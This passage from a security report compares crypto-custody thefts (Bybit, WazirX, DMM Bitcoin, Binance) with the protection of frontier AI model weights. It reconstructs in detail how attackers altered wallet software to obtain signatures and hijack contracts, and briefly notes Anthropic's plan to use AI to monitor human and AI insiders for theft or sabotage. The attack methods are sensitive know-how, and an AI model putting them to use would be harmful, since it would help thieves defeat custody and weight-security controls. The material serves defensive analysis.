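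| People who can approve each other | At 1% each | At 5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4% | 9% |
| 20 | 1.7% | 26% |
| 50 | 9% | 72% |
| 100 | 26% | 96% |

These probabilities are again made up, and two compromised accounts might not be enough to take the weights, since an attacker would still face limits on outgoing data and copy-resistant interfaces. But the table supports the RAND experts who wanted access cut to the low tens. It also suggests a compromise with those who opposed the cut. If 100 people may request access but only five separate security staff may approve it, the 26% chance at a 1% risk each falls to about 3%. A developer could therefore limit approval to a handful of people without taking researchers off their projects. The five would need especially strong protection and enough time to read the requests.

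One objection to a small group is that it slows research, and Anthropic has started to measure by how much. In May 2026 it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, according to its updated Frontier Safety Roadmap, it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security practices, mostly to test how much these practices reduce productivity. It also planned to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon. The roadmap does not report the measured loss of productivity, which would help to settle the dispute.

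Anthropic also gives no headcount in its 2025 report, in the account of weight security in its February 2026 Risk Report or in the public, partly redacted roadmap. The numbers in circulation come from an argument about the wording of its policy. Anthropic does not claim that its ASL-3 protections stop "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access to them. Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote there that he and the people he asked had taken the term to mean about 50 to 100 people. He thought the number would be more like 2,000 to 3,000 if it included staff at the cloud companies that host Claude.

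An Anthropic employee replied that most of the people the definition covered worked at Anthropic, and doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to weights. The two were partly counting different people, since the employee meant those with permission to access the weights, while Habryka meant anyone who could reach the machines, physically or digitally, with or without permission. The employee did not know why the policy used the wider wording. Neither count was measured. The wider one is more useful for judging what an attacker could exploit, but it gives little indication of how hard those people would find it to extract the weights.

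OpenAI and Google are no more specific. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 account of its research systems that several people must approve access to the storage for research weights. It did not say how many people have access, and the statement does not cover the copies of the weights that serve customers. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels on RAND's scale for models with dangerous capabilities. Those levels imply limits on access, but the framework gives no number.

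Outsiders would learn a lot from a count of people with authorised access, broken down by type as in RAND's limits. The count would help attackers very little, since they need names. A developer might still hesitate to publish it, because a high number would be embarrassing.

### What human approval cannot cover

At a crypto custodian, wrongly approving a wallet transaction can release the wallet's whole balance within minutes, and nobody can reverse the transfer. A wrong approval at an AI developer gives someone a temporary session, but a thief still has to copy a very large file past whatever limits and alarms exist, so the developer has another chance to stop the theft.

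However, AI developers cannot require people to approve every use of a model's weights, as custodians can for every withdrawal from a cold wallet, because programs read the weights constantly. A service loads them whenever it starts another copy of the model or replaces a failed machine, and the chips then use them for every word of every answer. The service would stop working if a person had to approve each read.

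Human approval therefore covers only some of the ways to reach the weights, such as an employee requesting access, making an additional copy, or changing the code that handles the weights. Programs that use the weights have standing permission to read them, so an attacker who takes over the program that serves the model can read the weights without a second employee's approval.

This makes code review the most important two-person rule at an AI developer, because it determines what the programs with standing permission can do. It works only if the code that runs is the code people approved. For SL3, RAND asks developers to keep a protected master copy of all software that affects the security of the weights and to compare the running copies with it frequently. Confidential computing can make the same check before it releases the key to the weights. Neither check would catch an attacker who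 exploits a flaw in approved code while it runs, so developers also have to monitor what the programs do.

Anthropic's goal for January 2027 is to have complete central records of its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for signs of theft, sabotage and suspicious behaviour by human and AI insiders. A second signature is required before an action goes ahead, whereas such monitoring usually finds a problem after it has begun. That can still be soon enough to stop the theft of a file that takes days to copy, but by then a thief with a stolen wallet signature has already moved the funds.

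## The Bybit theft of February 2025, step by step

On 21 February 2025, Bybit's signers approved a seemingly routine transfer of ether, Ethereum's currency, from the exchange's cold wallet to a warm one. The Star's *A US$1.5bil hack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that chief executive Ben Zhou logged on to approve it, and that his finance chief called thirty minutes later to tell him they had been hacked. The thieves never had Bybit's keys, and investigators found no sign that they had entered its systems. The thieves had broken into Safe, which supplied Bybit's wallet software, seventeen days before the transfer.

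Bybit hired two security firms, Sygnia and Verichains, and released their preliminary findings on 26 February. Safe hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and published a preliminary post-mortem on 6 March. All three firms traced the attack to Safe's systems. Safe accepted this finding despite having strong reasons to dispute it, so there is little doubt about where the attack began. heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* reports that some details are missing because the thieves deleted their malware and the laptop's record of typed commands.

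### The break-in at Safe

On 4 February a Safe developer downloaded a program that posed as a stock-investment simulator, probably after someone the developer trusted suggested it. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), which quotes the post-mortem at length, says the program contacted a web address registered only two days earlier. The program gave the thieves control of the developer's laptop. Safe described the developer as one of very few staff with higher access.

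Safe ran its website on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud service. Staff logged in with a password and a second proof of identity, known as multi-factor authentication. AWS then issued a session token, a temporary pass that let them make further requests without logging in again. Anyone who copies a valid token gets the same access without the second proof. The thieves took the developer's tokens from the laptop and were inside Safe's AWS account by 5 February.

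The thieves also tried to register their own multi-factor device, which could have given them lasting access. *Bit ByBit*, a re-creation of the attack by the security software company Elastic, explains that AWS blocked this because the stolen tokens lacked the required proof of a multi-factor login. The tokens lasted 12 hours, so the thieves presumably had to keep stealing new ones. They worked the same hours as the developer to blend in.

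The thieves still left clues. Their requests came from a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location, and identified the sender's computer as running Kali Linux, a system made for breaking into networks. An alarm for either would have been easy to set up. Yet the thieves explored the account for almost two weeks and, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, remained undetected until the theft.

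The attackers replaced one of the website's program files on 19 February at 15:29:25 UTC, according to forensic findings quoted in Richardson (2025), *Bybit Forensic Investigation Determines $1,480,000,000 Hack Stemmed From Vulnerability in Safe Wallet*. Elastic lists the developer's exact permissions as unknown, but they were evidently broad enough for someone with one stolen login to change the live website.

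### How the altered page collected three signatures

Safe's website runs as a program in the user's browser. It drafts transactions, sends them to the user's hardware wallet for signing and shares the signatures with the other signers. Other customers also loaded the altered version, as Ledger Insights notes, but it behaved normally for them. Sygnia found that the added code acted only for two wallet addresses, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). One was Bybit's, and the other probably belonged to the thieves, perhaps for testing.

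Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct the next steps from the code:

1. A Bybit signer drafted an ordinary transfer on Safe's website.
2. When the signer pressed the button to sign, the code saved a copy of the draft and replaced its contents. The destination became a contract the thieves controlled, the amount became zero, and the type of operation changed.
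3. The signer's device received the replacement and signed it.
4. The code restored the original draft, attached the new signature and sent both to Safe's server.
5. The next signer's browser showed the original transfer, and the code made the same replacement again.
6. Once the thieves had three signatures, they sent the replacement transaction to Ethereum themselves.

The signatures could be combined only if all three signers had signed exactly the same data, so the code inserted the same fixed values each time. This also explains why Sygnia found the altered file on every computer that had started or signed the transaction. Safe's server did not check whether a signature matched the draft that came with it. Safe has since added that check. Safe's wallet contract accepts a fully signed transaction from anyone, so the thieves did not need Bybit to submit it.

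Rekt's *Not So Safe*, an anonymous and polemical account, gives 14:13:35 UTC as the time of the malicious transaction and 14:15:13 as the time the thieves put a clean file back on Safe's website. That fits Sygnia's finding that the clean-up came two minutes after the transaction. The altered file had been live for almost 47 hours. A copy survived in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and Sygnia found others in files stored by the signers' browsers.

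### Why Ethereum accepted the transaction

The three signatures were valid because the signers' devices had signed the malicious transaction with approved keys. Ethereum had no record of what the web page had displayed, so it could not detect the deception.

The most important change was to the type of operation, from an ordinary call to a delegatecall. In an ordinary call, a wallet contract sends money or instructions to another contract, which works with its own data, whereas in a delegatecall the wallet runs the other contract's code on the wallet's own data. A function in the thieves' contract used this access to overwrite the address of the program that controlled the wallet. The thieves named the function "transfer" and gave it the same format as an ordinary token transfer, so its encoded form began with the same characters.

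When the transaction ran, the old program accepted the three signatures and then ran the code that replaced it. BlockSec counts five withdrawals under the new program, which needed no signatures:

- 401,346 ether;
- 90,375 stETH, 15,000 cmETH and 8,000 mETH, all tokens that represent ether its owners have staked;
- 90 USDT, a token worth about a dollar each.

The thieves took about 515,000 units of ether and ether-based tokens. Published totals for their value range from $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion, and the higher figure implies an average price of around $2,900 per unit.

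### What the signers could have seen

Bybit's signers used hardware wallets made by Ledger, according to BlockSec. The devices kept the keys safe, but each signer had to check whether the device and the web page showed the same transaction.

A Safe approval is a message with named fields, such as destination, amount, data and type of operation. A device that supports EIP-712, an Ethereum standard for readable messages, can display these fields. A device without that support makes the owner sign without seeing them. Rivas and colleagues show both displays on a Trezor, a different brand of wallet, so their pictures don't establish what Bybit's signers saw.

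If the devices did display the fields, the signers could have noticed that the destination was not Bybit's warm wallet, the operation type was 1 instead of 0, and the amount was zero. The zero was the easiest to spot, since a person who expects to send a large sum should notice it without knowing how Ethereum works. The data field was harder to check because it was a long string of characters, which EIP-712 can label but without translating the instruction encoded in it.

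The operation type, delegatecall, was also a weaker warning than it seems in hindsight, because Bybit had used a similar-looking, legitimate delegatecall to move mETH tokens on 14 January. A signer who remembered that transfer could have mistaken the new one for another like it, though the new one transferred zero tokens, which makes no sense.

Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, told Communications of the ACM for *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device. The outcome makes that almost certain. They were not necessarily unusually careless, because comparing strings of characters on a tiny screen is tedious and nearly every previous transfer had been genuine. All three also relied on the same web page, so they shared a point of failure that adding more signers who used that page would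 not have removed.

### Attribution and Bybit's response

On 26 February the FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). It listed about 50 Ethereum addresses that had held stolen money and asked exchanges and other services to block them, but its notice does not give the evidence for the attribution. Others provided some evidence. The blockchain investigator ZachXBT linked the movements of the money to Lazarus, a common name for North Korean state hackers. Mandiant also attributed the break-in to TraderTraitor, and The Hacker News says the group had previously tricked crypto developers with similar Docker projects (packaged programs that run in isolation).

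Bybit kept withdrawals open. Zhou said he would have stopped them if the thieves had come through Bybit's own systems or one of its hot wallets, according to CoinGeek's *Crypto largest heist part 1*. Keeping them open was risky, because Sygnia's finding that Bybit's systems were clean came only days later, but it worked. Zhou said Bybit had processed all withdrawals within 12 hours, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack*, which reprints the New York Times article.

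The exchange borrowed to cover the gap in its reserves and told customers they would not lose money. It offered 10% of any recovered money to whoever retrieved it, and 5% to exchanges and mixers (services that blend many users' coins to hide their origin) that froze it. Soon afterwards Bybit moved about $3 billion more in crypto, and Zhou had to announce publicly that the move was planned.

### Testing the controls one by one

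Several controls at Bybit and Safe worked as designed but did not cover this attack. The table separates them from the controls that were missing.

| Control | State in February 2025 | Would it have stopped this theft? |
|---|---|---|
| Keys held in hardware devices | In place | No, the devices signed the false transaction |
| Three signatures | In place | No, all three signers relied on one page |
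| Multi-factor login at Safe | In place | No, it only blocked the thieves' own device |
| Server check of signature against draft | Missing, added later | Only until the thieves changed their method |
| Independent decoding before signing | Missing or ineffective | Yes |
| Ban on replacing the wallet's program | Missing | It would have saved most of the money |
| Delay on such replacements | Missing | Probably, with a separate way to cancel |
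| Cap on each payment | None reported | Not by itself |
| Dedicated signing network | Not known | Not if it loaded Safe's website |
| Integrity check on the web code | Missing or ineffective | Yes, if kept outside Safe's AWS account |

The easiest fix would have been to check the transaction independently. A signer could have taken the warm wallet's address and the amount from Bybit's own records, calculated the transaction's hash on a separate computer and seen that it differed from the one on the device. This works even with blind signing, because the signer only needs to compare two hashes. It would have added a few minutes to each transfer, a small delay for a wallet holding $1.5 billion.

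Bybit could also have automated the check, as Rivas and colleagues suggest, with an internal service that compares each transaction with preset rules. The service would have to act before the third signature, because once three signatures existed, the thieves could collect them and submit the transaction without Bybit. It would also need its own source of information. In the October 2024 theft from Radiant Capital, described in CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, test runs of the transaction failed to reveal the fraud.

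A ban on replacing the wallet's program would have worked even if nobody noticed anything wrong. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit needed only a simple contract that could send ether and tokens, with no delegatecalls to arbitrary contracts. Such a contract would also have let the devices display each payment in readable form. But a custodian can't fix a bug in a contract it can't change, so it would have to move the money to a new one.

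Even with the ban, the thieves could have swapped the recipient's address in the transfer the signers intended to make and stolen that one payment instead of the whole wallet. A cap on each payment would have limited that loss, and a list of approved addresses in the contract would have prevented it.

A cap on transfers alone would not have limited the loss. The malicious transaction moved zero ether, so it would have passed any limit, and the thieves would have removed a cap written into the wallet's program when they replaced that program. Bybit could have reduced the loss by spreading the money over more wallets. With ten equal wallets, a single false approval would have cost about $150 million.

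A delay on program changes would have worked mainly because Bybit expected the ether to reach its warm wallet. If ordinary transfers still went through at once, staff would soon have noticed that it had not arrived. They discovered the actual theft in about half an hour, so a delay of a few hours might have been enough.

But they would then have had to cancel the change. If they had tried to do that through Safe's website, the altered code would probably have replaced the cancellation with another copy of the malicious transaction. The independent guardian that BlockSec suggested would avoid this, provided it could cancel without using that website.

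Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends separate hardware and networks for signing. This is good practice and protects against thieves who enter through a firm's office computers, but the Bybit thieves did not enter that way. Even a clean signing computer would have received the altered code when it loaded Safe's live website. Separation would have helped only if Bybit had also run its own checked copy of the software.

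*The Safe{Wallet}/Bybit incident report and mitigation strategies*, by the security company Distrust, recommends doing that on laptops that have never been online, using software that several engineers have independently built and verified. Distrust considers a wallet hot if any part of the system depends on trusting a networked component, so by its definition Bybit's cold wallet was hot. This definition is stricter than the industry's usual one, but it describes what happened better.

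Browsers can check the integrity of a script by comparing its hash with an expected value listed in the page. But the page and the scripts often sit in the same storage, as they apparently did at Safe, so someone who can change a script can also change the listed hash. Rivas and colleagues conclude that this kind of check would have stopped the thieves only if they had been unable to alter the page.

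A separate program running outside Safe's AWS account could have compared the live site with the approved version every few minutes, and would have had almost 47 hours to raise the alarm. Distrust also suggests having one engineer deploy new code and another independently verify it. This addresses the basic weakness at Safe, where one developer's access was enough to change the code every customer ran.

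### Warnings before the theft

According to Andersen's *Safe Wallet releases update on $1.5b Bybit hack, lists new security enhancements*, Bybit had noticed some months earlier that the free version of Safe's software did not work properly with its other security services. As a result, Zhou could not see the full details of the transfer he was approving. heise online's *Biggest theft in history* quotes Zhou as telling the New York Times, "We should have switched to a better system and moved away from Safe."

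After noticing the problem, Bybit knew that its approvers lacked a clear view of what they were signing, but it carried on with large transfers. That is a more serious criticism of Bybit than its use of free software, since Safe was widely used and a paid product that showed signers only its own web page would have had the same weakness. The problem Bybit noticed was not a sign that anyone had broken into Safe.

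There were public warnings too. The Radiant Capital thieves had taken about $50 million by showing signers a legitimate transaction in Safe's interface while sending a different one to their hardware wallets. They had infected the signers' own computers, so a firm that had studied the case might have concentrated on protecting its laptops. Comparing hashes against an independent source would have exposed both frauds. The security company Check Point had also published a warning the previous July about attackers misusing the same function of Safe's contract, according to Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident*.

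### Who was responsible

Bybit says its infrastructure was not compromised and that the thieves used a Safe developer's credentials to deceive Bybit's signers. Sygnia's investigation supports the claim about the infrastructure. Bybit paid for that investigation, but Safe's own inquiry agrees about how the thieves got in.

Safe first reported no sign of unauthorised access, according to *(Not So) Safe{Wallet}* (2025), but by 26 February it had confirmed that thieves had compromised a developer's machine. In a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), the wallet team said that outside researchers had found no vulnerabilities in Safe's contracts or in the source code of its website, and that Safe had rebuilt its systems and replaced all its credentials. The claim about source code is accurate but gives limited comfort, because customers ran the copy on the live website, which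 the thieves had altered.

Critics put more of the blame on Bybit. Hasu, of the Ethereum research company Flashbots, argued that Bybit should have assumed the website might be compromised and verified the message independently, as CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* reports. Changpeng Zhao, former head of the rival exchange Binance, asked how the thieves had got past the check on several signers' Ledger devices. Charles Guillemet of Ledger told the New York Times that such a theft was "completely unacceptable" in 2025. Ledger made the signers' devices, so it has an interest in blaming others.

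Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) argues that Bybit could have found the weakness by listing each outside system it relied on and asking what would happen if that system were hostile. Trail of Bits sells this kind of analysis, and the weakness is easier to see in hindsight. Still, the Radiant theft had already shown that Safe's interface could display one transaction while the device signed another.

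These accounts are compatible. Safe's poor control over its website let the thieves in, and under Bybit's procedure a single transaction could empty the whole wallet after a supplier's failure. If the signers followed that procedure, the people who designed it are at fault. A procedure with an independent hash check would have caught the fraud. Safe could reasonably expect customers holding very large sums to make such checks, but it also designed a product in which three approvals of one unreadable message could remove every protection.

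### Recoveries and later findings

In the first days, some Ethereum researchers estimated that Bybit had recovered more than $100 million, including $43 million in mETH, according to The Block. In early March, Zhou reported that about 77% of the stolen $1.5 billion was still traceable, 20% (about $300 million) had "gone dark" and 3% (about $45 million) was frozen. The frozen amount is smaller than the earlier estimate of recovered funds, possibly because Zhou's figures left out money that Bybit had already got back.

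By early March the thieves had converted 417,348 ether, about 83% of the total, into bitcoin spread over 6,954 wallets. The Wilson Center puts the converted share at about 86% by 20 March. Bitcoin has no issuer that can freeze coins, so the exchange could expect to recover even traced coins only if they reached a company willing to block them or the police seized the keys.

In June 2025, Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* reported that recovery work was continuing and announced new security audits, stronger wallets and better information security. Bybit still attributed the theft to a compromised outside service. BlockSec's February 2026 review gives the same account of the attack as the first investigations and calls the difficulty of reading complex transactions on a hardware wallet an unsolved problem for the industry.

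## Other robbed crypto firms, and custodians with no known key theft

Three other large thefts help show whether Bybit was typical. DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange, lost about $308 million in May 2024, and the Indian exchange WazirX lost about $230 million that July. Binance, the world's largest exchange by trading volume, lost about $6.34 billion on 29 October 2026, more than four times Bybit's loss. The FBI attributes the DMM and Binance thefts to TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it blames for Bybit. CoinDesk's *WazirX, Liminal Custody Blame Each Other* (2024) reports that the analysis company Elliptic also suspected North Korean hackers in the WazirX theft.

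### DMM Bitcoin and WazirX

DMM used wallet software from Ginco, a Japanese supplier. According to the FBI's account, summarised in SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack* (2024), a hacker posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn approached a Ginco employee in March 2024 and sent them a malicious script disguised as a pre-employment test. The FBI says the hackers then used stolen session cookies, which keep a user logged in, to impersonate the employee on Ginco's internal communications system. They probably used that access to alter a genuine transfer request from DMM. The thieves who robbed Bybit in February 2025 also began by getting a supplier's employee to run their code and then using the employee's login.

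DMM's controls appear to have been weaker than Bybit's. The regional finance bureau that supervised DMM ordered improvements in September 2024 after an on-site inspection, according to the Financial Services Agency's *FSA Weekly Review No.605* (2024). *Japan's DMM Gets Biz Improvement Order over Bitcoin Loss* reports that DMM had concentrated authority over both system operation and security in a few people. DMM had also broken the regulator's guidelines by not storing its private keys in separate places. These findings don't show whether the keys were offline, but if DMM kept them together, requiring several signatures would have added little protection.

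WazirX's security looked stronger on paper. Kroll's *Recovering from the Unrecoverable*, by the advisers who restructured WazirX's debts, says the thieves breached a cold wallet. According to Liminal, whose custody platform WazirX used to operate the wallet, it ran on a Safe contract and needed four of six signatures. WazirX staff held five of the keys, and the sixth was in a Liminal HSM, which signed once WazirX's platform had authorised a transaction.

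WazirX also restricted payments to approved addresses, but the malicious transaction replaced the wallet's program instead of making a payment, as *A deep dive of the $230 Million WazirX Compromise* explains. This gave the thieves control of the whole wallet. Thieves did the same to Bybit seven months later.

WazirX and Liminal both deny responsibility. In a report quoted by PYMNTS, WazirX says Liminal's interface displayed one transaction while the signers signed another. Liminal says the attack began with three compromised devices at WazirX. Inc42's *WazirX's Crypto Heist* reports that WazirX's preliminary investigation traced the attack to Liminal's infrastructure, and that Liminal hired its own forensic auditors. At Bybit, the supplier accepted the blame, which made the findings much easier to trust.

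Even if WazirX's laptops were compromised, that would not fully clear Liminal. Thieves who had deceived three WazirX signers would still have needed a fourth signature, either from another deceived WazirX signer or from Liminal's HSM. Liminal says its key follows WazirX's authorisations. A co-signer that approves whatever the client's system sends it adds a signature but not an independent check.

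There were also signs of trouble before the theft. The deep dive lists three transactions that failed shortly beforehand, drawing on Liminal's account:

- Liminal rejected one because a signature didn't match.
- It rejected another because the transaction's details didn't match the data to be signed.
- A third reached Ethereum with one invalid signature and failed there.

Safe had no such check when thieves robbed Bybit. Liminal's check spotted the mismatches, but the theft still went ahead. A signature that a server rejects remains valid for whatever the device actually signed, and anyone with a copy can use it until the wallet completes another transaction with the same serial number. The thieves may have collected some of their signatures from the attempts Liminal rejected. A custodian should therefore treat a mismatch as a possible break-in and stop all signing until it finds the cause.

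### Binance

Binance had no outside wallet supplier to blame. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) summarises the exchange's initial report, which describes a campaign lasting months:

1. In June 2026 an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a common tool for installing software on Macs. Binance replaced his laptop and credentials, but the attackers had already learned his role and his colleagues' names.
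2. In September they invited another engineer to fake job interviews and had him download a coding test onto a company computer. Binance's security software did not recognise the malware in it.
3. On 20 October they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of two wallet engineers. One held a token that allowed its owner to start new programs on Binance's servers.
4. On 29 October they started a program of their own, which sent requests to Binance's internal signing service.

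Binance says it has found no evidence that any private key leaked. The signing service produced valid signatures for the thieves, and no employee had to approve them. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) reports that the main Ethereum wallet the thieves emptied had processed more than 31 million transactions, far too many for people to check.

The thieves first sent themselves bitcoin, XRP and other coins in ordinary payments, starting at 20:05 UTC. The Ethereum wallet held more than $2.5 billion in 64 assets, and emptying it that way would have taken 64 signatures. They instead used EIP-7702, a feature Ethereum introduced in May 2025. It lets the owner of an ordinary address sign an instruction that makes the address follow the rules of a chosen program, mainly to bundle several payments.

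Such an instruction works only if it includes the wallet's current transaction number, which kept changing as customers withdrew money. The thieves therefore had the service sign 50 copies, each with a different upcoming number, and submitted them together. One copy matched, and a few minutes later a single transaction moved about $2.53 billion.

Evidently nothing in the signing service blocked 50 instructions to hand over the wallet. A hot wallet has to pay unfamiliar addresses all day, so a custodian can't restrict it to a short list, but the custodian rarely needs to change the program that controls the wallet. Binance could have banned such instructions inside each signing machine or required a person to approve them. Neither measure would have stopped the ordinary payments, which needed limits on amounts and speed.

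Binance's shared control of the key also slowed its response. *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that Binance uses multi-party computation, the method behind threshold signatures. Stopping withdrawals did not cancel the instruction on the blockchain, and Binance had no single key that could cancel it immediately. It needed a special procedure, which it finished at 00:10 UTC, nearly four hours after the instruction took effect. Donnelly writes that Binance's own systems kept sending money to the wallet in the meantime. Custodians that use threshold signatures should therefore rehearse an emergency cancellation, and automatic refills should stop as soon as staff suspect a theft.

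The account of the break-in comes from Binance, which says outside experts still have to review it. The first version, the *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, mentioned one compromised laptop, and the company soon reported more points of entry. Outsiders can check the movements of money on the blockchains.

### How typical Bybit was

| | DMM Bitcoin | WazirX | Binance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the keys offline? | Not settled publicly | Yes, a cold wallet | No, hot wallets |
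| Did several people approve? | Authority concentrated in a few | Yes, four of six signatures | No, several machines signed automatically |
| Could signers see what they signed? | Probably not, as thieves altered the request | WazirX says its screens were wrong | No person looked |
| Who ran the signing software? | Ginco | Liminal | Binance |
| Who supervised the firm? | Japan's financial regulator | India, mainly against money laundering | Several countries, including Abu Dhabi |

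Bybit's protection failed in a way typical of these thefts. The thieves corrupted the software or messages that determined what the keys signed, and nobody has shown that they copied a private key in any of these cases. In the DMM and Binance cases, as at Safe, they got in through an employee's computer. WazirX kept its keys offline but was still robbed, because the false transaction reached the people who could use the keys.

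Binance, by contrast, had no outside supplier to attack, which weakens the idea that a firm can solve the problem by running its own software. Doing so removes the risk of a careless supplier but makes the firm's engineers and their computers the obvious target.

The thefts also provide little evidence that supervision alone prevents theft. DMM was already subject to Japanese rules on key storage, and inspectors reported its failings only after the theft. But these three cases can't show what supervision achieves elsewhere, because they leave out supervised firms that weren't robbed.

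Binance's theft was by far the largest in dollars but not as a share of its assets. The Block's *Binance* (2026), an account favourable to the exchange, puts the loss at about 4.4% of its assets, while WazirX lost close to half. Binance presumably kept most of its money where the signing service could not reach it, so separating hot and cold storage limited the loss even though the hot-side controls failed. A month earlier, 4.4% would not have seemed a dangerously large share to keep in hot storage, but it came to over $6 billion.

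Binance's hot wallets are also the closest match to a model that serves the public, because in both cases programs have standing permission to use the secret. An attacker who can start a program inside the company's systems gets that permission.

### Custodians with no known theft of keys

Coinbase's custody arm, BitGo, Anchorage Digital and Fidelity Digital Assets hold keys mainly for funds and companies. No theft of customers' keys from any of the four is publicly known. A large theft of coins is hard to hide, so the lack of known thefts is fairly good evidence that none has happened.

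Customers can still lose coins when no keys are stolen. In 2021 thieves took coins from at least 6,000 customers of Coinbase's ordinary exchange. They already had the customers' passwords and used a flaw in the way Coinbase recovered accounts by text message. The thieves didn't steal Coinbase's keys or need them, because its systems accepted the thieves as the account owners. Coinbase reimbursed the customers.

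BitGo, like Liminal at WazirX, was a supplier to an exchange that was robbed. In 2016 thieves took about 120,000 bitcoin, then worth around $72 million, from Bitfinex. Withdrawals needed two of three keys. BitGo held one, and its service co-signed the fraudulent withdrawals. BitGo said it had found no breach of its own servers. It was not Bitfinex's custodian, so the theft doesn't count against its custody record.

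Choosing today's large custodians also leaves out firms that failed. Prime Trust, a Nevada trust company that held crypto for other businesses, found in 2021 that it could no longer open some older wallets holding customers' coins, although nobody had stolen the keys. It went into receivership in 2023.

### The bribery of Coinbase's support staff

Coinbase disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had paid support workers outside the United States to copy customers' data, including names, home addresses, images of identity documents and account balances. Coinbase said the workers had no access to passwords, private keys or customers' funds, and that its institutional accounts were unaffected. The criminals demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction.

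Coinbase's filing with Maine's attorney general lists 69,461 people affected and dates the breach to 26 December 2024. The company estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million, including refunds to customers the criminals had tricked into sending them coins.

The workers did not need malware because their job involved looking up customers. In the months before the ransom demand, Coinbase had noticed some of them opening records without a business reason and fired them. It connected those cases to a single campaign only after the demand arrived, more than four months after the breach began.

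Strong protection for keys therefore doesn't show that a firm protects its other secrets equally well. Customer data also resemble model weights more than keys do, since the firm can't make a stolen copy useless. A firm with some of the best-known custody in the industry took months to grasp the extent of such a theft, even with the help of a ransom demand, which a spy would not send.

### What a clean record is worth

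The four custodians have been in the custody business for roughly 30 years between them. If each had a chance $q$ of being robbed in any year, independently of the others, the chance of no theft in 30 years of operation would be

$$(1-q)^{30}$$

If $q$ is 5%, the chance of a clean record is about 21%, so a clean record would not be surprising. If $q$ is 10%, the chance is about 4%. The record therefore makes a yearly risk of 10% or more look unlikely, but we can't use it to tell 5% from 0.5%, a difference that matters a great deal to clients.

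Binance's record is not a fair comparison for this, because Binance is in the comparison because thieves robbed it. It had also lost about 7,000 bitcoin from a hot wallet in 2019, so it has had two large thefts in about nine years. A fair rate for exchanges would have to include every exchange of similar size, robbed or not.

The number of attacks also matters. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that Binance claims to have stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. One success in 58 attempts is a rate of about 1.7%. At that rate, a firm with the same defences that faced only five attempts would have about a 92% chance of avoiding a theft. The rate is rough because Binance decides what counts as an attack.

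This objection applies less to Coinbase, which holds the coins of most American bitcoin funds and is therefore among the richest targets in the industry. North Korean hackers are unlikely to have ignored it for years, so its record is better evidence of strong defences than that of a small custodian few thieves have heard of. Without a count of attempts like Binance's, outsiders can't tell how much better that evidence is.

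Exchanges and custodians also differ in their work. An exchange has to pay customers within minutes, on many blockchains and in hundreds of tokens, whereas a custodian's clients often hold for months and can wait. This difference may be shrinking, since some custodians also handle many tokens and Coinbase has sped up its cold storage. If Fidelity had to process Binance's withdrawals, it would need hot wallets and automatic signing, and its present record would be little evidence of how well it could protect them.

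## Suppliers, staff devices and insiders at AI developers

The thieves who robbed Bybit got in through a supplier's employee. AI developers also depend on suppliers, contractors and staff laptops, and since 2023 outsiders or dishonest employees have exploited all three. None of the known cases involved an outsider taking the weights of a closed frontier model, but in several the developer learned what had happened only from a tip, a journalist or another company's disclosure.

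### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The New York Times broke the story in July 2024. According to its sources, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

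By that reasoning, a company discloses a theft if it harms customers. Copying a model's weights might not directly harm any customer, so a developer could use the same test to justify not disclosing a much more serious theft.

Staff messages can also help a later attacker, because they may show who works on what. Binance's attackers had gathered such details months before they got in. OpenAI said it had addressed the incident, but the public accounts give few details of what it changed.

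### The engineer who took Google's chip documents

The best-documented insider case is that of Linwei Ding, whom Google hired in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleged that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The Wire China, a magazine that followed the trial, later put the total at more than 14,000 pages, and prosecutors called 2,425 of them trade secrets.

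The stolen documents described Google's AI chips, the systems built from them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists no model weights among the stolen secrets.

Google had many of the usual safeguards. It required two-factor login, logged file transfers, and limited access to the stolen documents to employees whose jobs involved them, including Ding. He copied text and screenshots into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which prosecutors said helped him avoid immediate detection.

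The investigation went like this:

1. On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, and Google's security staff noticed.
2. On 8 December an investigator questioned him by video. Ding said he was not leaving Google and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. The investigator closed the case. Ding was in China during the call.
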